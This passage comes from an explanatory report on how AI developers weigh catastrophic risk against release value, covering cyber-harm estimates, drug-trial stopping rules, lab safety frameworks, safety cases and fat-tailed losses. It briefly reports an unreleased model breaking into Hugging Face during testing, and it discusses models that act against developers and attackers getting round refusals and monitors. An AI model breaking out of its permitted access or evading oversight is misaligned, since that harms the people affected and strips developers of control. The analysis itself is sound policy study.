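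Anterola and colleagues compared these figures with $1 billion a year, a benchmark adapted from a California law that treats a single incident causing more than $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. To bring the figures below that benchmark, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if any customer could use the model. Anthropic chose the arrangement in the third row for Fable 5. Whether that release adds harm on this scale depends on how many attackers the filters stop. They had no measurements of this, so they assumed that filters remove about half the danger.

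Many of the other inputs are also the researchers' judgements. They chose the number of attacks of each kind, the success rates and the harm per success so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion. They assumed that AI does not help defenders, though even if it cancelled out all the added harm from the simpler attacks, about $18 billion would remain. They also assumed that AI does not raise the success rate of attacks that would have happened anyway. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that row would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Anterola and colleagues say that nobody should use the figures in a release decision without independent validation.

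The figures also provide little information about tail risk. Nearly $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud, common malware and ransomware against smaller firms, where AI adds many modest losses. The four most sophisticated kinds of attack, including attacks on critical infrastructure, together add only $0.25 billion, because the researchers assumed that newcomers who attempt them with AI's help will nearly always fail. If the newcomers succeeded as often as today's elite attackers, these attacks would add $3.6 billion. The worst attack in the model costs $10 billion. Including a $1 trillion disaster would require adding a row to the model, with the same unknown probability as in the release example.

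### Why biological risk has no figure

Anterola and colleagues also tried the formula on biological weapons but concluded that there was too little evidence to produce a figure. For cyberattacks, researchers can check each part of the formula against records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no useful record of attempts, success rates or casualties.

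Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks sets an upper limit on their probability. That limit is loose, because even if the chance of an attack were 14% a year, there would be a 5% chance of twenty years without one. At $1 trillion per attack, a 14% chance would mean $140 billion of expected harm a year. A run of safe releases is likewise weak evidence about the next one.

Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information. Models now do very well on questions about planning, but planning advice can at most double the overall chance of success for someone who would have managed the planning half the time without AI. Laboratory skill and access to materials seem to be the harder obstacles,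 and few tests measure how much AI helps with them.

Trials with people have given mixed results. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and plans written with only the internet. Anthropic's own trials measured how much its models improved participants' protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so both the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the fall to Opus 4.6 could be noise.

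The barriers may also be weakening. Anterola and colleagues cite robots that take over laboratory work and AI tools that help non-specialists design gene edits. A low estimate based on today's obstacles could soon be out of date, so they propose tracking the later stages of an attack and asking panels of experts to estimate each one. No such set of estimates exists yet for biology.

### When another test is worth paying for

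When a company is unsure of a probability, it can release an AI system, hold it back or find out more. The *value of information* is how much new evidence would improve the expected result of that decision, so evidence that could not change the decision has no value.

Suppose the developer in the $2 billion example thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The expected value of releasing now is 0.9 × $1.9 billion − 0.1 × $8 billion, or $0.91 billion, so the developer should release if it has to decide today. If a perfect test could identify the true risk, the developer would release only when the risk was low and would expect 0.9 × $1.9 billion, or $1.71 billion. The test is worth up to the difference, $0.8 billion. A test that detected only half of the dangerous cases, with no false alarms, would be worth $0.4 billion. Either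 test would justify a delay that cost $300 million in sales.

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, did this calculation for a real AI system with invented costs. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British safety principle under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is out of proportion to the benefit. The researchers trained an image classifier to look for three kinds of defect in X-ray images of welds. They then compared three ways of using it:

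- **Manual:** an inspector, whom they assumed never to make mistakes, checks every image at £350 each.
- **Automated:** the company acts on the classifier's answer alone.
- **Hybrid:** an inspector checks an image only if the classifier reports one of the two more serious defects.

| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
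| Porous (gas pockets in the metal) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Incompletely joined | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The costs cover inspection, repairs and the expected cost of failures from defects the classifier misses. The hybrid method is cheapest for sound welds, and the manual method for welds with any of the three defects. If the defects are equally common, the hybrid method costs less overall than the manual one when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. This threshold is a break-even probability like the one for the $2 billion release, except that an engineer can estimate the share of sound welds by inspecting some.

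The last row matters most for severe harm. In testing, the classifier correctly identified all 60 of the incompletely joined welds, yet the automated method costs over £1,000 more per weld than the manual one. Because 60 correct results do not prove that the miss rate is zero, the researchers' statistical model assigns about a 1 in 64 chance to passing such a weld as sound. An average failure costs about £97,500, so the expected cost of misses is about £1,500 per weld. At these costs, the classifier would need to identify about 270 such welds in a row correctly before the automated method became cheaper.

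Di Francesco and colleagues put the value of further testing at no more than £5,107 for 100 images of incompletely joined welds. If the tests would cost more than that, the company should skip them and choose the best method on the evidence it has. More testing was worth nothing for sound welds, because no plausible result would have changed the choice. They conclude that a company should concentrate its testing where the results could change a decision, which may not be where it is most uncertain.

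An AI developer can use the same reasoning but lacks comparable data. The researchers had 246 test images with known answers, and a failure was very unlikely to cost more than a few hundred thousand pounds. A developer has no collection of past disasters on which to measure its error rate.

### Precise answers from uncertain inputs

The most serious objection to counting severe harm as a cost is that most of the inputs are judgements, and multiplying them produces a figure that looks more reliable than they are. The British financial regulator's review of the 2008 crash, which Di Francesco and colleagues quote, blamed complex models that dealt badly with extreme events and gave banks false assurance. Koessler and colleagues add that a company can exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimate it wants.

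*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on the inputs. Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for one of nine scenarios. They disagreed much less about success rates, which must fall between 0 and 1, than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which have no upper limit. Their disagreement also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable, so it was greatest for the most important systems.

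The researchers also had language models estimate the inputs in the role of experts. The models' estimates gave a lower total risk than the people's, with more confidence. A company could therefore lower its risk estimate by replacing the people on its panel with language models, without making its own AI any safer. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Treating the inputs as independent can also cause errors. More criminals will probably attempt an attack if it succeeds more often, but the method of Murray and colleagues leaves out this link. If AI doubled the success rate and the better odds drew in 50% more attempts, the harm would triple, while an estimate of the direct effect alone would show it doubling.

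Supporters reply that firms make these judgements whether or not they write them down, and that a written model lets them see which ones matter. In the release example, a developer that puts the chance of disaster between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000 gets the same answer at both ends, because the whole range is below the break-even point of 1 in 500. If its range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the answer depends on where in that range the probability falls. Raising the value of the release from $2 billion to $3 billion would only move the break-even point to 1 in 333, so the developer would learn more from studying the danger than from refining its sales forecast.

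This kind of check, known as *sensitivity analysis*, makes the cyber estimate more useful than its weak inputs suggest. Under the researchers' assumptions, unrestricted public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year whether cybercrime already costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. It still does if AI defences cancel out all the added harm from simpler attacks. The result for vetted customers is less certain because it depends on how well the vetting works, so it is worth measuring the safeguards, which a company can do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose going further with Bayesian networks, models that link each uncertain quantity to the ones it depends on. A company can then use each new test result or incident report to update every estimate it affects.

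The reply is convincing when the whole plausible range lies on one side of the break-even point. When the range extends to both sides, the analysis shows what to investigate but does not settle whether to release. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, firms use risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them.

Sensitivity analysis can also test only the inputs a model contains. To keep their method simple, Murray and colleagues set to zero the term that normally accounts for unforeseen routes to harm. They also expect the method to underestimate total risk when losses are fat-tailed, meaning extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average, and recommend modelling such risks separately.

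## The case for a safety limit that profit cannot offset

Some people want a company to reject any release whose risk of severe harm to other people exceeds a fixed level, and to compare profits only among the releases that remain. GSK's tenfold safety margin worked this way.

A safety limit differs most from counting harm as a cost when a release is very valuable. The $2 billion release was worth making as long as the chance of a $1 trillion disaster stayed below 1 in 500. If the same release were worth $100 billion, the break-even probability would be 1 in 10, and a company that counts harm as a cost should accept a 9% chance of disaster. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would refuse that risk however valuable the release was. Supporters of a limit see this as its main advantage, since most of the people who would suffer the disaster never agreed to the risk and would receive little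 of the $100 billion.

### How a drug trial stops

In most large drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the company do not know who is taking the new drug. A data and safety monitoring board, a committee of outside doctors and statisticians, sees the results for each group during the trial. If patients on the new drug are doing worse, the board recommends stopping. Its job is to protect the patients, so it does not consider what the drug might earn.

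The company still makes the formal decision, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can overrule it with a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. The FDA can impose a hold if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The hold lasts until the company has answered the FDA's objections, whatever the project is worth.

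Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib shows how much money a company may have to give up. The drug raised "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer wanted it to succeed Lipitor, its best-selling product. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) reports that Pfizer had invested $800 million and expected sales of around $20 billion a year. In the phase III trial, about 15,000 patients took Lipitor's active ingredient, and half of them also took torcetrapib. By the start of December 2006, 82 patients in the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The monitoring board recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the drug's development on 2 December. The final count was 93 deaths to 59, or about one extra death for every 220 patients who took the drug.

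Risk-adjusted net present value would eventually have led to the same decision, since no regulator would approve a heart drug that raised the death rate. A limit makes more difference while the evidence is still uncertain. Suppose finishing the trial would have cost $100 million and an approved drug would have been worth $50 billion. Based on value alone, Pfizer should have continued as long as the chance of approval was above 0.2%. It would have kept giving patients a drug that was probably killing some of them because there was a small chance that the early results were wrong.

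### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

An AI developer can't wait for deaths to accumulate before it stops, so it ties its limits to what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that AI companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to define the points at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also cite a count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Of 12 published safety policies, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

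The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in three areas, each with two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
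| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

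When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft. In biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards before its own staff use the model on a large scale. When a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

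OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group is less independent than a drug trial's monitoring board, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can act without it. There is also no equivalent of the FDA to back up the group. The White House forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, but it used national security powers, not a routine safety review.

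In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on Astra after finding that the model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model at that level. OpenAI had written in its framework that it expected to update the rules before any model got that far, but it announced the rewrite in the same month that it paused Astra. It explained that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The threshold did interrupt a valuable project, but OpenAI was still working out what the threshold should require when Astra reached it.

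Any policy like this also needs people to apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels. Anterola and colleagues, writing in July 2026, used version 3.0, published in September 2025. A model crosses the cybersecurity threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because this threshold is based on the resulting damage and OpenAI's are based on what a model can do, the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

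Google DeepMind also uses alert thresholds, which are test scores meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a company body such as the AGI Safety Council must approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Before launching a model at a critical level externally, the company reviews whether it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. These councils are all part of Google, so its senior executives could presumably overrule them.

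Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more often. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current one, the fourth revision since version 3.0 in February. The first risk report under version 3 covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems working inside powerful organisations. For the more capable models that might help with known weapons, Anthropic filters answers in real time, rewards outsiders who find ways round the filters, and protects the models against theft. It planned to publish a risk report on all four dangers every three to six months. These reports cover every model it has, including those that only its own staff use.

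The policy has a notable gap in cybersecurity. Version 2.2 described dangerous cyber abilities but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues observe that Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but that the policy does not commit it to act on the results. Anthropic therefore relied more on its own judgement than on a threshold when it restricted its Mythos models in 2026, mainly because of their hacking ability.

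Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions. High-risk cases also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board and may not directly hold company stock. This gave the trustees, who have less to gain from a release, some influence over it, though they are still part of the company's governance.

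### Safety cases

Thresholds determine when a company needs safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. One way to do this is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They require the company to show that its system is safe enough, even if no one has shown that it is dangerous.

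The argument divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each of them. OpenAI's framework includes the parts of such an argument. To support the claim that criminals can't use a model to cause severe harm, the company can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to get round the refusals. It can also argue that monitoring would catch criminals in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. Evidence might include how much effort expert testers need to defeat the refusals, how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered weakness, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

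If the model itself might cause the harm, the company can argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that its overseers would stop it, or that it lacks access to the systems it would need. OpenAI asks for at least one good argument for every plausible known route to severe harm. The safety case leaves out any route nobody has thought of, as did the risk model that Murray and colleagues built.

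Several safeguards together can also look stronger than they are. Suppose refusals, monitoring and customer checks each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If every trick that defeats the refusals also hides the request from the monitors, one in 100 does.

In September 2026, OpenAI began to extend this approach from release to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard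 to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each increase in an AI model's ability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, with a review before each move. During training, models have no live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The reviews resemble a drug company's stage gates, but they assess whether a model is safe enough rather than whether it is likely to succeed. Outsiders could check the 35-second claim by timing a halt, but they would find it much harder to check whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the claim a safety case is meant to support.

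### A limit still accepts some risk

Setting a fixed limit still requires deciding how much harm is tolerable. Even a drug trial's monitoring board has to accept some harm. If torcetrapib had made no difference, a gap as wide as 82 deaths to 51 would have arisen by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the board had good reason to stop the trial. A gap of 75 to 58 would have arisen by chance about one time in seven, and the trial might well have continued even though more patients were dying on the drug. A board that stopped at every small difference would end many trials of good drugs.

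An AI developer makes the same kind of choice when it decides what evidence is enough. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get past a model's safeguards and never succeed. The true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 10,000 people with bad intentions each tried once, about ten might get through. A company that releases the model on this evidence has accepted that possibility, even if its policy describes the risk only as "sufficiently" small.

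A limit that ignores benefits can also lead to a bad decision. If the $100 billion release had a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be about $111 million. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would still refuse the release and give up nearly $100 billion, some of which would have gone to its customers. That refusal is hard to defend if the risk estimate is reliable.

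The best argument for the limit is that the estimated chance of disaster may be unreliable. This release would be a bad bet only if the true chance were about 900 times higher than the estimate. Errors that large are possible, since forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 have ranged from 0.01% to more than 20%, partly because of differing definitions. A limit therefore makes most sense for harms whose probability nobody can estimate well, such as biological attacks. The case for ignoring the benefits is weaker for familiar kinds of cybercrime, where companies can check their estimates against records.

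A company could use estimates of expected harm to choose its limit, and then keep to that limit however profitable a release looks. Koessler and colleagues recommend something close to this. Anterola and colleagues tried to do it for cybersecurity, but they found that companies had set their existing thresholds ad hoc, with little justification.

Capability thresholds also fail if a company misjudges what its model can do. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities, Constantin reports. OpenAI now requires monitoring of every token during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. That added cost gives a company an incentive to decide that a model falls below the threshold.

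### When a competitor releases first

In the drug industry, a competitor's bad results can make other companies more careful. Garzón-Vico and colleagues report that after torcetrapib failed, AstraZeneca ended a similar project and Merck slowed its own while it studied the underlying biology. An AI company, by contrast, can treat a competitor's dangerous release as grounds for relaxing its own limit.

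OpenAI's framework has a clause on marginal risk for this situation. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even without the clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

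The reasoning is sound when the competitor's model already gives criminals everything they need, because strict safeguards would annoy honest customers and protect almost nobody. But attackers can try more than one model. Suppose a competitor's safeguards stop half of all attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. If every attacker who fails with the first model tries the second, and the failures are independent, 50.5% of attackers succeed. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards until they stop only 60%, they are still better than the competitor's, but 70% of attackers succeed. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule this out, provided that the calculation is correct.

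Small increases in risk also add up. If ten developers each added a tenth to the existing risk, together they would double it, though each might consider its own share insignificant. Koessler and colleagues' worry about circular reasoning applies here, because each company's release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Anthropic's risk reports guard against this by assessing both the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment would show the accumulated danger, but a company can publish it and still release its model.

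### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic came close to the pure form of this view in 2023, when it pledged never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that pledge in February 2026 and committed the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that making "unilateral commitments" did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

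Anthropic argues that one developer's restraint does little if the others carry on. It describes safety as a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what several developers do. Amodei adds that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

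The new policy puts more weight on disclosure. Besides the risk reports, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, nearly three months early. That is a real result, but the company chose the goal, judged its own success, and can change its goals along the way.

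In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the four dangers from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do other beneficial things, such as favouring especially helpful uses of AI, making safety practices practical for others to adopt, and informing the public about AI. By then its reasoning was much closer to weighing harm against benefits than to setting a fixed limit, but Anthropic did not give the numbers an outsider would need to check the result. A company that believes it is more responsible than its competitors will nearly always find a large benefit in its own survival at the frontier.

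Critics say that Anthropic gave up its limit when the limit began to matter. A pledge to hold back is easy to keep while a company's models are weak, and it is most useful when competitors are racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told TIME he worried that without clear tripwires the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm. The change also weakened the case for trusting voluntary limits, since Anthropic had presented itself as the most cautious of the leading developers.

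Later events give Anthropic some support. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No rule required the pause, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Legal limits would also bind Anthropic's domestic competitors, which would answer much of Kaplan's objection to acting alone. Amodei says Anthropic has taken its first voluntary steps towards these principles and hopes to formalise them over time.

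## The case against expected value when losses could be ruinous

A company that sets a safety limit overrides its expected-value calculation but can still accept the arithmetic. Some economists, statisticians and philosophers think the calculation itself is a poor guide when a loss could be ruinous. The expected value may depend on extreme losses that nobody has seen, a single loss may stop the company from making enough bets for its results to approach the average, or nobody may know the probabilities.

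### Averages that depend on events nobody has seen

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) explains fat tails by comparing weight with wealth. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so adding one person to a crowd hardly changes its average weight. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion people, so adding that person can greatly change the crowd's average wealth.

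The standard model of a fat-tailed loss is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

The *tail index* α measures how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower index means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm / (α − 1), where m is the smallest loss, and the worst fraction q of losses makes up a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. Otherwise, the average loss is infinite. The table assumes m is $1 million.

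| Tail index | Average loss | Loss exceeded 1 time in 1,000 | Share of expected loss from the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | $10 million | 1% |
| 2 | $2 million | $32 million | 3% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $100 million | 10% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $534 million | 53% |
| 1.05 | $21 million | $720 million | 72% |

Suppose the tail index is 1.1 and a company has careful records of 500 losses. There is a 61% chance that none of them belongs to the worst 1 in 1,000, and in that case they will probably average about $5 million, less than half the true figure. The company could instead use the records to estimate the index, but the standard error would be about 0.05, too large to tell 1.1 from 1.05. The average loss is nearly twice as high at 1.05.

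Taleb and colleagues argue that losses tend to be thin-tailed when they happen independently in different places, and fat-tailed when one failure can set off others. Before 2008, banks had reassuring data from decades of calm, during which they were becoming more dependent on one another. AI could produce the same pattern, since a flaw in a widely used model could hurt thousands of companies in the same week. But there have been too few AI disasters to estimate a tail index, which measures how fat the tail is, so any specific value, such as 1.1, is only an illustration.

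### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries, when climate change might have ruined the economy. The worse the economy could be by then, the more that extra unit is worth.

Let C be future consumption after any damage, with today's consumption set at 1. An extra unit is worth C^(−η) to people in that future, where η measures how strongly they dislike risk. With η = 2, people with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now. Apart from a discount factor, the amount worth giving up today for one extra future unit is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures.

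If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, very bad futures become unlikely faster than they become painful, so the average pain is finite. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a tail that shrinks only as a power of the size of the disaster. Pain grows exponentially with that size, and exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the average pain is infinite however large n is.

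Weitzman did not think an infinite answer was useful, so he put a floor under consumption, based on a number, λ, for how much a society would give up to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If λ is 100, it would give up about 1% of its consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction. His *dismal theorem* is that, for any fixed amount of data, the average grows without limit as λ grows. More data helps for any given λ, but a critic can always propose a larger λ.

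The results of Weitzman's formulas depend heavily on λ. With η = 2, a society facing a catastrophe of probability q would pay a share qλ / (1 + qλ) of its consumption to prevent it. For a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, he uses λ = 1,000 and gets 83%. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000. He thinks the best anyone can hope for is an estimate of λ accurate to within about a factor of ten.

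Weitzman concludes that the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the less safe it is to ignore. Analysts often do the opposite, leaving out very unlikely disasters because the probabilities are too speculative. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes of this kind, though he thought climate change more worrying. His argument matters less when total damage has a known limit, as with a drug in trials, where the company can lose no more than it invests.

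### How fat a tail has to be

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubts that its conditions often hold. He compares the problem to deciding how far from a fault line people may build. A planner might start with earthquakes that happen once a century and choose 100 metres, then include rarer and rarer ones. If the distance soon levels off, the tail matters but the planner can still find a best policy. If it keeps rising to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best policy, and the dismal theorem describes only this case.

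Nordhaus shows that a fat tail alone does not make Weitzman's average infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, future consumption has a Pareto-like tail with parameter k, and the average is infinite only if risk aversion (η) is at least k + 1. With k = 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than most economists assume. Weitzman's own examples use 2.

To estimate k, Nordhaus measured the change in output per person over each ten-year period in data on 188 countries for 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods. The largest fall was 89%, in Liberia between 1984 and 1994, during its civil wars. Nordhaus estimated k at 4.2 for all these disasters together, which is too high for the theorem to apply.

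For falls of more than 70%, which were nearly all from Liberia's collapse, the estimate of k dropped to about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. That is still too high for the theorem to apply at a risk aversion of 2, but the tail looked fatter for these worst disasters. Past national disasters may also be a poor guide to global ones, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, while a worldwide disaster would leave no unharmed neighbours.

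Nordhaus also objects that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not compare policies. If an asteroid could destroy the Earth and nobody could stop it, the danger would be immense but would not affect any decision. Similarly, a developer's decision depends on the risk that the release adds, which could be small even if the total danger from AI is enormous. This objection is strong when competitors already sell equivalent models, but much weaker for the first model that can do something dangerous.

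Weitzman anticipated the suggestion that analysts could avoid an infinite answer by capping the damage or cutting off the tail. He replied that the answer would then depend on where they put the cap, and that they have no good way to choose it. Nordhaus responded that evidence can sometimes supply a cap. He used ice-core records to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. No physical record provides a similar limit for AI.

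### Losses that end the series

Even if a company accepts fat tails, it can rely on gains and losses evening out over many decisions only if it survives the losses. If a developer makes fifty releases, each with an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

A gamble shows how expected value can mislead when ruin is possible. A player stakes everything on each round, with a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies the player's expected wealth by 0.99 × 1.1, or 1.089, so someone who cares only about expected wealth should always play again. After 50 rounds, expected wealth is about 71 times the starting amount, but the player has a 39.5% chance of having nothing. After 500 rounds, expected wealth is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times the starting amount, but the player has only a 0.7% chance of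 having any money.

Taleb and colleagues call this a *ruin* problem. Ruin is an *absorbing barrier*, a state with no way back. Each small risk can seem reasonable on its own, but people who keep taking such risks will almost certainly be ruined eventually. With a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin each time, the cumulative chance passes 50% after about 6,900 exposures.

A drug company with 20 projects can absorb one failure because the other 19 continue. But if each project also had an independent 1% chance of bankrupting the company, the chance of bankruptcy would rise from 1% with one project to about 18% with 20. Adding projects spreads ordinary losses, but it increases the risk of ruin when any one project can bankrupt the company.

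Spreading the releases among companies limits the damage when a failure bankrupts only its maker, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. If fifty developers each make one release with a 1% chance of bankrupting its maker, the industry will lose half a company on average, and the rest will carry on. If each release instead has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, the chance of at least one disaster is still 39.5%, however many companies share the releases.

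The best reply is that a complete expected-value calculation already includes the cost of ruin. Suppose a release earns $1 billion and has a 1% chance of destroying the company. If the company's future business is worth $300 billion, the expected loss is $3 billion and the release is a bad idea, but if that business is worth $50 billion, the expected loss is only $0.5 billion and the release is worthwhile. The mistake is to value each release separately, as though the company would survive whatever happened.

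Taleb and colleagues think this reply fails for humanity as a whole, because permanent destruction does infinite harm and any chance of it outweighs any finite gain. But if the harm is infinite, a 1 in 10 chance of ruin and a 1 in a billion chance have the same expected harm, so a developer could not justify spending anything to reduce the risk from the first to the second. Treating the harm as very large but finite avoids this problem.

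The arithmetic also depends on the risk staying the same. If the first release carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of ever having a disaster stays below 2%. If the risk falls more slowly, to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on, disaster is still certain in the long run, but the chance over fifty releases is only 4.4%. Developers who say they can control the odds are making a claim about which pattern holds. The risk could just as easily rise as models become more capable.

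### When nobody knows the probabilities

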